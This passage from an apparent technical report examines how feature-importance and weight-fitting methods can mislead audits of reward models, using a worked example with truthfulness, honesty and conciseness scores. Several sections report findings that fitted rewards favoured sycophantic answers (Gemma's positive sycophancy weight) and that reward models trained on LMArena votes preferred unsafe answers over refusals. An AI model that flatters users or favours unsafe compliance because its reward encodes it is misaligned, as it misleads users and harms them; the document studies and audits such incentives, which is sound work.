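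Strobl and colleagues tested their version of conditional shuffling on twelve simulated inputs. Four had correlations of 0.9 with one another and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Another four were independent, with weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0. Ordinary shuffling greatly overrated the correlated inputs. Conditional shuffling gave the two correlated inputs of weight 5 almost the same importance as their independent counterparts, which the researchers took as a better reflection of the truth. But exact conditioning on a linear model would have given those two inputs only about 13% of their counterparts' importance. The match presumably arose partly because the cells were coarse and the forest tended to split on correlated inputs.

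Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, make the strictness of the conditioning a threshold that the user sets. Two auditors who choose different thresholds can therefore report different importance for the same input of the same model, and it is not obvious which threshold is right. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, argue that whether extra credit for correlated inputs counts as bias depends on the application. A geneticist may want the extra credit, because a cluster of correlated markers can help to locate the one that matters.

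### Refitting without the input

Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, avoids artificial inputs altogether. The auditor deletes the honesty scores, fits a new model to what remains, and compares the two models on fresh answers. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Regression*. With squared error, and with the best possible predictor in both cases, the quantity is

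LOCO(j) = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²],

where μ predicts the rating from all inputs and μ₋ⱼ predicts it from all except input j. Estimating it takes one extra fit per input. That is cheap if only the final step that combines the components needs refitting, but expensive if the component is part of a large network.

In the example, the best model without honesty has a weight of 0.95 on truthfulness and 0.5 on conciseness. Truthfulness takes over most of honesty's work, so the loss rises only from 1.00 to 1.0475. The results for each deletion are:

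| Inputs removed | Increase in loss after refitting |
|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.0475 |
| Truthfulness | 0.0475 |
| Conciseness | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness and honesty | 0.95 |

Conciseness scores about five times as high as truthfulness, although the raters care equally about both and the correlated pair accounts for almost four times as much of the signal as conciseness. *HelpSteer2* found a correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness. If the pair were that strongly correlated, conciseness would score nine times as high as truthfulness.

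These LOCO values are exactly half the conditional permutation values for model B. Hooker and Mentch prove that this ratio holds approximately for any weighted sum fitted by least squares to inputs that depend on each other linearly. In their simulations, the two methods also ranked inputs in the same order for forests and neural networks. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives that LOCO shrinks as correlation grows while ordinary permutation importance does not, but it doesn't recommend one over the other.

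Both kinds of shuffling test one fitted model, whereas LOCO compares the best predictions available with and without an input. LOCO would therefore give the same result whether the developer had deployed model A or model B. An auditor who mistakenly subtracts model A's loss of 1.05 from the refitted model's 1.0475 gets an importance of −0.0025 for honesty, because the refitted model fits slightly better than model A.

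### Testing against knockoffs

Sometimes an auditor only needs to know which components add anything. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the inputs that serve as controls. The auditor must make the copies without looking at the ratings. Swapping any set of inputs with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all inputs and copies unchanged.

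The auditor then fits one model, for instance a lasso, to the originals and copies together, and subtracts the absolute weight of each copy from that of its original. If a component adds nothing to the others, this difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of components with differences below −t is therefore a cautious estimate of how many components that add nothing have differences above t. The auditor can choose t to keep the expected share of false discoveries below, say, 10%.

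The guarantee assumes that the auditor knows the joint distribution of the inputs, but not how the ratings depend on them. This assumption suits reward models better than many other applications, because an auditor can estimate that distribution by scoring many answers without asking anyone to rate them. The method also suits a rubric with dozens of items better than a reward with three inputs, because it estimates the share of false discoveries by counting. On genetic data from patients with Crohn's disease, Candès and colleagues made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

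Correlation between inputs makes knockoffs less sensitive. If truthfulness and honesty get equally distinct copies in the example, each copy must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original, so it takes many ratings to tell copy and original apart. The method fails if one input is an exact function of the others. Candès and colleagues give a case in which the outcome depends on the sum of two inputs and a third input is their difference. Any two of the three determine the remaining one, so all three count as adding nothing, even though together they predict the outcome well.

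### Correcting for correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call the shrinkage of LOCO "correlation distortion". For a weighted sum, they split LOCO into two factors:

LOCO(j) = βⱼ² × E[(Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ | the other inputs])²].

The first factor is the squared weight, which is 0.25 for both honesty and conciseness. The second is the part of the input's variance that the other inputs don't explain. It is 0.19 for honesty and 1 for conciseness.

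Their correction divides LOCO by the second factor. In the example, this gives all three inputs 0.25, which matches the raters' equal concern for them. But when that factor is small, dividing by it also magnifies estimation error, so estimating honesty's weight as precisely as conciseness's takes about five times as many ratings.

For models other than weighted sums, dividing by the unexplained variance reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. In simulations with a correlation of 0.8, *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) found that the corrected version still underrated correlated inputs. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), also by Verdinelli and Wasserman, gives a fuller correction. It calculates what LOCO would have been if honesty had been independent of the other scores and the ratings had still depended on all of them in the same way. This requires predictions for combinations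 of scores that hardly ever occur, which is also the problem with shuffling. In one of the paper's simulations, a second input was roughly three times the square of the input of interest, which left large regions without data, and the fully corrected score was far too low.

Verdinelli and Wasserman call this trade a "Faustian bargain" and recommend the simpler correction. They also found that the estimate depends on the type of model the analyst fits. Standard random forests increasingly underestimated the corrected score as the correlation rose, even when the true relation was a weighted sum. Fitting a linear regression first, then a forest to its errors, largely fixed this.

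If two inputs are identical, the fully corrected score is still defined, but it cannot be estimated from any amount of data. Verdinelli and Wasserman think it makes more sense to report that the importance cannot be estimated than to report the zero that LOCO gives. This seems right for oversight, because a developer who sees a zero may stop looking, whereas an infinitely wide interval would show them that they need to collect different answers.

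*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that an importance measure need not always correct for correlation, because the right choice depends on what the user wants to measure. A developer deciding whether to keep paying for an honesty judge may reasonably want the uncorrected figure, since it shows how much predictive accuracy the judge adds. But someone asking whether the raters care about honesty needs the corrected figure.

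### What a near-zero score supports

The measures give very different pictures of the same three inputs:

| | Truthfulness | Honesty | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, model A | 1.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Permutation, model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conditional permutation, model A | 0.19 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Conditional permutation, model B | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.50 |
| LOCO | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
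| Corrected LOCO | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A LOCO value near zero for honesty supports the narrow claim that, on answers like these, the honesty score adds little to the prediction of ratings once the other scores are known. It does not show that the reward model ignores honesty, since model B gives it as much weight as conciseness. It also does not show that raters are indifferent to honesty.

Suppose a developer reads 0.0475 as negligible, deletes the honesty score and refits. Predictions on ordinary answers barely get worse. But the answer that is correct about its subject and contains a lie about checking sources (T = 1, H = −1, C = 0) now gets a reward of 0.95, where model B gave it 0. The deletion removed the only penalty for the lie, and the audit data contained too few such answers for this to raise the loss much.

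Even the narrow claim needs a lot of data. Standard confidence intervals are unreliable when LOCO is near zero, because LOCO is a squared quantity and its estimates follow a different distribution there. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore widen the interval on each side by the standard deviation of the outcome divided by the square root of the sample size. With 1,000 answers in the example, this adds 0.047 on each side, which is about as large as honesty's LOCO value, so an auditor with that sample could not distinguish honesty's real contribution from none.

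According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), a conditional score clearly above zero implies that the input and the outcome remain associated once the other inputs are known. An ordinary permutation score above zero does not imply this, since the input may be associated only with other inputs. Even the conditional score does not show whether raters care about honesty itself or about something nobody scored, such as a modest tone.

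### Explaining a preference dataset

Movva and colleagues' method, called WIMHF after the title of their paper, looks for the features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones without a list of components drawn up in advance. It has three steps:

1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. Train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite these differences as 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair.
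2. Have GPT-5 describe each feature from five pairs in which it is strong. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and only features whose values correlate significantly with its judgments survive.
3. Estimate how each feature relates to people's choices with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that one answer wins.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, including LMArena, HH-RLHF and comments from Reddit. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so the results provide little evidence of how much people value truthfulness.

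Together, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The features recover a reported 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. This share ranges from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, so on HH-RLHF the features do not capture most of what a reward model can learn. In another check, 60% of the explanations annotators wrote for their choices matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

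The 31-point penalty for refusals was the largest effect on LMArena. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer was typically a proper refusal of a toxic request, while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

The regression behind this figure includes one feature at a time and controls only for the difference in word count, so it does not measure what refusal adds once the other features are known. For example, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points on LMArena. Refusals may contain less formatting, in which case some of the refusal penalty could be due to that difference.

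In the example, regressing the ratings on honesty with only conciseness held fixed gives honesty a coefficient of 0.95, nearly twice its true weight of 0.5. The coefficient would still be 0.9 if the true weight were 0, as in model A. One-at-a-time regression thus overstates correlated inputs that work in the same direction, whereas LOCO understates them.

Movva and colleagues found that voters also disfavoured answers that avoided sexual content. This effect persisted when the researchers controlled for refusals and when they removed pairs containing an explicit refusal. They also put the ten strongest features of each of five datasets into joint regressions, and 47 of the 50 remained statistically significant, including eight of the ten on LMArena. This makes the features less likely to be mere duplicates of one another, but the published 31-point figure still comes from a regression that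 controls only for length.

The finding supports a claim about the preferences only in the sense that LMArena voters chose refusals much less often than other answers of similar length. Context can also change how such a result is interpreted. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability cut an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of those prompts.

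A separate experiment by Movva and colleagues gives more direct evidence about reward models. They trained one on the original LMArena votes and others after reversing the votes in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models where guessing scores 25%, accuracy was 8.9% with the original votes and 46.2% with 1,000 reversed, with no significant loss elsewhere. Training on the original votes evidently made the reward model prefer unsafe answers. But reversing a vote reverses the training signal for every difference between the two answers, so the experiment cannot separate a penalty on refusing from a reward for the other answer's content.

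## Can the weights of a linear or sparse reward model be read as priorities?

When a reward model is a plain weighted sum, an auditor can read the weights directly instead of using SHAP values or shuffling. If honesty has a weight of 0.5, raising an answer's honesty score by one point adds 0.5 to its reward, provided its other scores stay the same. Developers often also treat a large weight as a sign that the raters care a lot about that quality. That inference is much less secure than the claim about how the model computes reward, because the weights also depend on how the components overlap, how well the judge scores them, and which fitting method the developer chose.

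### What a fitted weight estimates

A least-squares fit learns honesty's weight only from the 19% of the honesty score's variance that the other scores do not predict, which makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the weight on component j is

SE(wⱼ) = σ / √(n × Var(Xⱼ)) × √VIFⱼ, where VIFⱼ = 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of ratings, and Rⱼ² is the share of component j's variance that the other components predict. The variance inflation factor (VIF) is 1 for conciseness, which is unrelated to the other inputs, and 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26 for truthfulness and honesty.

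With 800 ratings, the standard error is 0.035 for conciseness and 0.081 for honesty. The 95% confidence interval would be about 0.43 to 0.57 for conciseness and 0.34 to 0.66 for honesty. The variance inflation factor would be 9 at the correlation of 0.943 found in *HelpSteer2*, and 50 at a correlation of 0.99.

The errors in the two correlated weights tend to cancel, because when the estimate for truthfulness is too high, the one for honesty is usually too low. The sum of the two weights has a standard error of 0.036, while their difference has one of 0.158. The auditor can therefore estimate the pair's combined weight almost as precisely as the weight for conciseness, but can estimate how it splits between the two far less precisely. With only 50 ratings, roughly one sample in seven would give truthfulness or honesty a negative weight, even though the raters value both.

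More data solves this problem. With 80,000 ratings, the standard error of the honesty weight is 0.008, so model A's weight of 0 is clearly different from the least-squares estimate. But a developer who accepts any model whose loss is within 5% of the best could still choose model A because it needs one fewer judge, and more ratings would give them no reason to switch.

Analysts often use the VIF to screen out overlapping features. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) remove any feature with a VIF above 5. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the 160,800 pairs of answers in HH-RLHF for 19 features, then regressed an open-source reward model's scores on those labels. With the other features held constant, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. This difference was −0.85 for an earlier version of the reward model that had not been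 trained on HH-RLHF. Both regressions used the same texts and labels, so the change is good evidence that the extra training shifted the model towards harmless answers.

The 2.09 itself is harder to interpret because the reward model scores the text, not the labels, and the regression holds constant only the features GPT-4 Turbo labelled. Revel and colleagues also caution that other LLMs may label some of the features differently.

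Screening by VIF has another drawback. In the example, truthfulness and honesty both exceed the limit of 5. An auditor who removes both can't make claims about either. If the auditor removes only honesty, truthfulness gets a weight of 0.95 and a reassuring VIF of 1, but nearly half of that weight reflects the raters' concern for honesty.

### Weights of exactly zero

Some developers use methods that set many weights to zero, because every judge costs money to run and a shorter list of components is easier to inspect.

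Best-subset selection tries every combination of a given number of components and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Suppose the developer wants two components in the example. Conciseness stays because it has the highest LOCO value. Truthfulness and honesty tie at 0.0475, so random variation in the sample decides which of them is kept. Two developers using the same raters and procedure could therefore end up with 0.95T + 0.5C and 0.95H + 0.5C, and make opposite claims about honesty.

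The lasso instead adds a charge for large weights. It minimises

½ × (average squared error) + λ × Σ|wⱼ|,

and a large enough penalty λ pushes some weights to exactly zero. When several inputs are highly correlated, chance tends to decide which of them the lasso keeps, according to *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection* (2020).

The lasso does not always thin out a correlated group, though. With unlimited data, the lasso weights in the example are 0.5 − λ/1.9 each for truthfulness and honesty and 0.5 − λ for conciseness. As the penalty λ rises, the weight on conciseness reaches zero first, because a unit of weight on truthfulness also captures most of honesty and so improves the fit more. The lasso almost always drops conciseness first with 800 ratings, but with 100 ratings it drops truthfulness or honesty first in roughly three samples out of ten. If a developer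 wants two components, best-subset selection and the lasso will therefore usually delete different ones, although the raters care equally about all three qualities.

A zero would be more informative if the lasso reliably kept the components that matter and dropped the rest. Zhao and Yu worked out when this happens in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (2006). Let S be the set of components with nonzero true weights, and predict each irrelevant component k from the components in S by linear regression, with coefficients bₖⱼ. Given enough data, the lasso can recover S if, for every irrelevant component,

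|Σ bₖⱼ × sign(wⱼ)| < 1,

where the sum runs over the components in S, and the left side stays clear of 1. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition and show that it is almost necessary as well as sufficient. The true weights must also be large enough to detect.

Suppose the raters weighted truthfulness and conciseness as model A does and did not care about honesty. Regressing honesty on truthfulness and conciseness gives coefficients of 0.9 and 0. Their sum is less than 1, so with enough ratings the lasso can correctly drop honesty.

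The condition fails if honesty is replaced with a score for polish that the raters also ignore but that has a correlation of 0.6 with both truthfulness and conciseness. The coefficients then add up to 1.2, and the lasso keeps polish at any penalty light enough to keep both relevant components. With λ = 0.1, polish gets a weight of 0.07 however many ratings the developer collects. The usual screening would not detect the problem, because no pairwise correlation exceeds 0.6 and no VIF exceeds 3.6. A rubric item that mostly picks up the judge's overall impression could easily have this pattern.

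*Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) notes that highly correlated variables can easily violate the condition. *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008), a review, concludes that under weaker conditions the lasso is still likely to find the relevant inputs, along with some irrelevant ones. Developers commonly choose the penalty that predicts best, which can also let in irrelevant inputs. A nonzero lasso weight is therefore a reason to look at a component more closely, but weak evidence that raters care about it.

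### Selecting the same components repeatedly

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed checking whether a selection survives changes in the data. *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018) describes the procedure:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data without replacement. Half the data is a common size.
2. Run a selection method such as the lasso on each one.
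3. Record how often each component is selected.
4. Keep the components whose selection frequency exceeds a threshold π, such as 0.9.

If the irrelevant components are interchangeable and the method does better than random guessing, the expected number of irrelevant components kept, E(V), satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p),

where p is the number of components and q is the average number selected per run. For a rubric of 89 items, with q = 8 and π = 0.9, the bound is 64 / (0.8 × 89) = 0.9, or less than one false selection on average. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough to fit all the components that matter. If 30 of the 89 items mattered, q = 8 would be far too small, but q = 30 would raise the bound to 12.6.

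Stability selection is better at preventing false discoveries than omissions. Suppose an auditor in the example uses it with best-subset selection of two components. Conciseness is selected in almost every subsample. The second component is either truthfulness or honesty, and because the two are exactly tied, honesty's selection frequency is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In about four out of five datasets, neither passes the 0.9 threshold, and the auditor reports only conciseness. In the rest, one of them passes by chance. Collecting more ratings does not change these odds.

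*Variable selection with error control* (2011) gives a more cautious version of the guarantee. It limits the expected number of components that are selected even though the underlying method would rarely choose them, and it does so without dividing components into relevant and irrelevant. On this reading, a stable component is one the method would probably choose again from similar data, though it may still stand in for something else that raters value.

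Two variants of stability selection try to deal with correlation between inputs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that if the lasso's penalty varies randomly from input to input, stability selection can find the relevant inputs even where the ordinary lasso's conditions fail. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) puts the inputs in order and removes the correlation between them before selection. Its guarantee requires each relevant input to come before any irrelevant ones correlated with it. An auditor who could be sure of the right order for truthfulness and honesty would already largely know which of them is relevant.

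### A constitution turned into 89 weights

Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights to a far larger set of components. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution, a published statement of how its Claude models should behave, into 329 rubric items. Each item covers one behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it. For example, overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are separate items.

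Many of these behaviours rarely arose in the experiments. The researchers kept items whose scores varied at least as much as those of a yes/no item that applies to one answer in ten, plus any they planned to adjust, which left 89. The other 240 have no weight because they provided too little information, so their absence from the reward doesn't show that they are unimportant.

An LLM then scored several candidate answers to each prompt on the 89 items. The prompts were political questions, harmful requests, requests for feedback on a piece of writing, and requests for job recommendations. The same LLM read the constitution and ranked the candidates by choosing the best one, setting it aside, and choosing again from the rest. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to such rankings. At each step, the probability of choosing answer i is

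P(i) = e^(rᵢ) / Σ e^(rₖ),

where the sum runs over the answers still available and each r is the weighted sum of an answer's 89 scores. The researchers repeated the process with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model produced 800 rankings, or about nine for every weight.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted sycophancy weight was positive for Gemma. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. To score sycophancy, the grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt, had the model answer again, and measured how much closer the original answer was to what the user wanted to hear.

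In Gemma's fitted reward, the positive weight on sycophancy means that an answer's reward rises if its sycophancy score rises and its other 88 scores stay the same. This claim needs no confidence interval because it describes a formula. It is also a good reason to correct the weight before training, as Gaebler and colleagues did.

The claim that Gemma prefers sycophantic answers needs more evidence. The paper and its appendices report no values for the fitted weights, no confidence intervals and no correlations between items, so readers cannot tell whether Gemma's positive weight and Qwen's near-zero weight differ by more than chance. The researchers released the scores and rankings, so an auditor could refit the model on resampled rankings and see how often Gemma's weight changes sign.

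A single weight can also mislead when items overlap. Suppose sycophancy had a weight of +0.3 and overly soft feedback a weight of −0.5. If a typical flattering answer scored one point higher on both, it would lose 0.2 in reward despite the positive weight on sycophancy. Checking for this requires the full set of weights and how the scores vary together.

In the feedback task, the user says they like the text in one version of the prompt and dislike it in the other, so a general preference for generous ratings should largely cancel out instead of being counted as sycophancy. But the scoring of harmful requests weakens the finding. The researchers set the sycophancy score to zero for the two original answers without running the test, while the refusal and the toned-down answer could get higher scores. If Gemma ranked the toned-down answers above the originals, this alone could raise the sycophancy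 weight.

Comparing weights between the three models also needs care, because in a Plackett–Luce fit, a model that ranks more consistently gets larger weights overall. A weight twice as large need not mean twice the priority. Each model also graded its own answers, so Gemma's weight on sycophancy could differ from GPT-OSS's because the two rank answers differently or because they score sycophancy differently.

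Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. Only the two items for political arguments could have either sign. On harmful requests, the constrained reward's rankings of answers agreed with those of five existing reward models about as closely as the unconstrained reward's rankings did. For GPT-OSS, the rank correlations were 0.35 to 0.45 without the constraint and 0.37 to 0.50 with it.

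The constraint is a sensible safeguard because it rules out a direct incentive for sycophancy. But an auditor can't treat the signs of the weights as findings, since the developers chose them in advance. Agreement with other reward models is also a poor test of individual weights, since changing some of the signs barely affected that agreement.

### Nominal weight and actual influence

Even a precisely known weight does not show how much a component affects which answers score highest. That also depends on how much the component varies and what it varies with. In a weighted sum, component j's share of the variance in reward is

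wⱼ × Cov(Xⱼ, r) / Var(r).

Model B gives all three components a weight of 0.5. But truthfulness and honesty each account for about 40% of the variance in its reward, and conciseness for about 20%, because truthfulness and honesty scores tend to rise and fall together. If the judge used half as much of the scale for conciseness, conciseness would account for 6% of the variance, even with the same weight.

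In a rubric, a criterion's influence also depends on its gain, the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that satisfy it and answers that do not. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tested what happens when developers use stated priorities as weights. In its dataset, PointRubric, the official weights count hard criteria three times as much as soft ones and define the correct ranking of the answers, so one would expect these weights to work best.

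The researchers tested two judges with each of five ways of converting scores into a reward, for ten combinations in total. Compared with equal weights, the official weights recovered the full correct ranking more often in four combinations, less often in four, and equally often in two. All the differences were under two percentage points. Weights from a small network trained on correct rankings did better than equal weights in nine of the ten combinations. The network's inputs included the judge's scores and each criterion's type, so it could compensate for the judge's scoring habits. This makes its weights useful, but they are not estimates of how much each criterion matters.

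Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse, even when the researchers used the correct labels to rescale them. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of PointRubric groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This is partly because a criterion with a small gain needs a large multiplier, which magnifies the judge's errors.

Errors in scoring also change the fitted weights, much more so when the scores are correlated, as those for honesty and truthfulness are. Suppose random error made up a fifth of the variance in the honesty judge's scores. Even with unlimited ratings, honesty's weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.22 and truthfulness's would rise to 0.76, because the more accurate truthfulness score would account for much of honesty's effect on the ratings. The same amount of error in the conciseness scores would only reduce conciseness's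 weight to 0.4. An auditor might conclude from the weights of 0.76 and 0.22 that the raters cared more than three times as much about truthfulness as about honesty, even though the gap came entirely from error in the honesty scores.

In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in real scores. They had Llama 3 70B rate the answers in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, such as respect for privacy. The more evenly a rule's ratings were spread over the scale, the less often its ratings favored the answer people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules. They also prove that a rule whose ratings resemble uniform random draws gets almost no weight in Bradley–Terry training that starts from small weights. A low weight on privacy could therefore mean the LLM was bad at rating privacy.

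Li and colleagues respond by giving less weight to rules with evenly spread ratings. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the opposite. It compares every pair of sampled answers to a prompt on each rubric item and computes each answer's win rate. An item gets more weight if its win rates vary widely, and less if they correlate with those of other items. In the example, where all three inputs vary equally, this part of the formula would give truthfulness and honesty 26% of the weight each and conciseness 48%. The method then blends these weights with preset ones. A model trained this way averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks of open-ended tasks, compared with 60.2 for one trained with only the preset weights.

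The two methods measure spread differently, so their claims about what makes a useful reward can both be true. But neither produces weights that an auditor could read as priorities. In MatrixReward, the data-based weights change with each new group of answers, and an item gets no data-based weight when all the answers tie on it, however much the developer cares about it.

### Asking people for what their choices leave out

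If choices cannot separate truthfulness from honesty, a developer can ask the raters directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues do this with a method called weights to words. An LLM lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into a small set of named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. The method then finds a direction in an embedding space that matches each dimension. After every choice, participants see what the model would infer about their tastes on three dimensions and can correct those inferences.

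The fit combines both kinds of information by minimising

(Bradley–Terry loss) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²,

where θ is the list of weights and θ̄ is the list that the participant's corrections suggest. The last term matters most where the choices say least. In the example, that is the difference between the weights on truthfulness and honesty, which has over four times the standard error of their sum.

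The middle term is a penalty commonly used to stabilise a fit, but it also affects how the fit divides weight between correlated components. Suppose again that the raters ignored honesty and had the weights of model A. In a least-squares version with λ = 0.1 and no feedback, honesty would get a weight of 0.225 and truthfulness 0.725, even with unlimited data. Similar weights on two correlated components may therefore come from the penalty rather than the raters.

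Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449, each of whom made 20 choices. Using ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This shows that the dimensions capture something relevant, but not that people think in those terms. For films, ten unnamed directions chosen only because the options varied most along them predicted choices about as well as the named dimensions did.

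When participants could confirm or remove each inference, accuracy rose by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not improve for films. When they could move each inference along a five-level scale, accuracy rose by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The gains were largest after a few choices and shrank as the number of choices grew.

The researchers also applied the pipeline to LLM responses but did not test it on people in that domain. They measured how independent the dimensions are using 1/VIF, the reciprocal of the variance inflation factor. This score averaged 0.54 for LLM responses, where the dimensions included conciseness, clarity and depth, and at least 0.83 in the other three domains. In the example, the score for honesty is 0.19. The researchers computed the scores after making the directions perpendicular, so the named dimensions may overlap more than the scores suggest.

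In the film study, participants who gave direct feedback by confirming or removing inferences clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one based on their choices alone, but their corrections did not make the predictions more accurate. Raters may likewise approve a list of priorities because it sounds like them, so an auditor should also check whether the corrected weights predict new choices better than the original ones.

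## How far can importance vary among reward models that fit equally well?

A weight, a SHAP value or a permutation score describes one fitted reward model. A claim about all good models, such as "any model that predicts these ratings this well rewards honesty", also depends on models the developer never trained. Statisticians have methods for finding the lowest and highest importance an input can have across all those good models. In the example, among models whose losses differ by no more than 5%, honesty's importance ranges from zero to far above that of conciseness.

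### The set of good models

Leo Breiman, who introduced permutation importance, also described the Rashomon effect: many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as

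R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε },

where F is a class of models chosen in advance, L(f) is a model's expected loss, f_ref is a reference model and ε is the tolerance. The reference can be the best model in the class or one already in use.

In the example, let F be all weighted sums of truthfulness, honesty and conciseness. Model B is the best of these, so it is the reference. With a tolerance of 0.05, model A is just inside the set.

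For weighted sums, Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, show that the set depends only on how the inputs and the outcome vary together. It forms an ellipsoid around the best weights, and correlation stretches it in the directions where one input can replace another. The lowest and highest weights on component j are

wⱼ* ± √(ε × VIFⱼ / Var(Xⱼ)),

where wⱼ* is the best weight and VIFⱼ is the variance inflation factor. For honesty, with a VIF of 5.26, the weight can lie anywhere from −0.01 to 1.01. If the inputs were uncorrelated, it would have to lie between 0.28 and 0.72, as the weight on conciseness does. At the correlation of 0.943 found in *HelpSteer2*, the range would be −0.17 to 1.17.

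The weights on honesty and truthfulness trade off against each other. The model with the highest honesty weight, 1.01, has a truthfulness weight of only 0.04. The two weights sum to between 0.77 and 1.23 in every model in the set, so the data constrain their total but not how it is divided between them.

Collecting more ratings shrinks the sampling error of a weight but not this range. Fisher and colleagues note that one standard kind of confidence interval is the range of a quantity over a Rashomon set whose tolerance falls as the sample grows. In the example, a tolerance of 0.05 gives honesty's weight the same range as a 95% confidence interval from about 77 ratings. A developer who treats a 5% difference in loss as unimportant is therefore no better placed to make claims about all good models with 80,000 ratings than with about 77.

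### Model reliance and its range

To measure how much a model uses an input, Fisher and colleagues start from permutation importance but take a ratio instead of a difference:

MR(f) = (loss after shuffling the input) / (ordinary loss).

Model reliance, MR(f), is the ratio of model f's loss after an input is shuffled to its loss before. A value of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the loss, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR(f) among the models in the Rashomon set.

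For a weighted sum with squared error, the reliance on input j is

MR(f) = 1 + 2wⱼ × [Cov(Y, Xⱼ) − Σ wₖ Cov(Xₖ, Xⱼ)] / L(f),

where the sum runs over the other inputs. For honesty in the example, this becomes 1 + 2w_H × (0.95 − 0.9w_T) / L(f). The reliance on honesty thus depends on the weight on truthfulness as well.

Finding the range requires a search over the whole class. Let S(f) be the loss after shuffling and L_max the highest loss that the tolerance allows. The lower end of the range takes three steps:

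1. Pick a number γ and find m, the smallest value of γL(f) + S(f) over all models in the class. For linear models both losses are quadratic in the weights, so a computer can solve this quickly.
2. Every model then satisfies S(f) ≥ m − γL(f). Dividing by L(f) shows that every model in the Rashomon set has MR(f) ≥ m / L_max − γ, as long as m is not negative.
3. Adjust γ by binary search until this lower bound is as high as possible.

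A similar search finds the upper end of the range. The method extends to linear models with a penalty on the weights and to some flexible curves, but Fisher and colleagues describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

Fisher and colleagues also define a version that uses conditional shuffling. The table gives both versions for the example with a tolerance of 0.05.

| | Weight | Model reliance | Conditional reliance |
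|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.01 to 1.01 | 1.00 to 2.81 | 1.00 to 1.18 |
| Honesty | −0.01 to 1.01 | 1.00 to 2.81 | 1.00 to 1.18 |
| Conciseness | 0.28 to 0.72 | 1.26 to 1.69 | 1.26 to 1.69 |
| Truthfulness and honesty together | 0.77 to 1.23 (sum) | 2.39 to 3.22 | 2.39 to 3.22 |

Shuffling the honesty scores can leave a good model's loss unchanged or almost triple it, depending on the model. But every model in the set relies on conciseness, and every model relies heavily on truthfulness and honesty as a pair. Even the model that relies most on the information unique to honesty relies on it less than any model in the set relies on conciseness. An auditor could defend any of these claims without knowing which model the developer chose.

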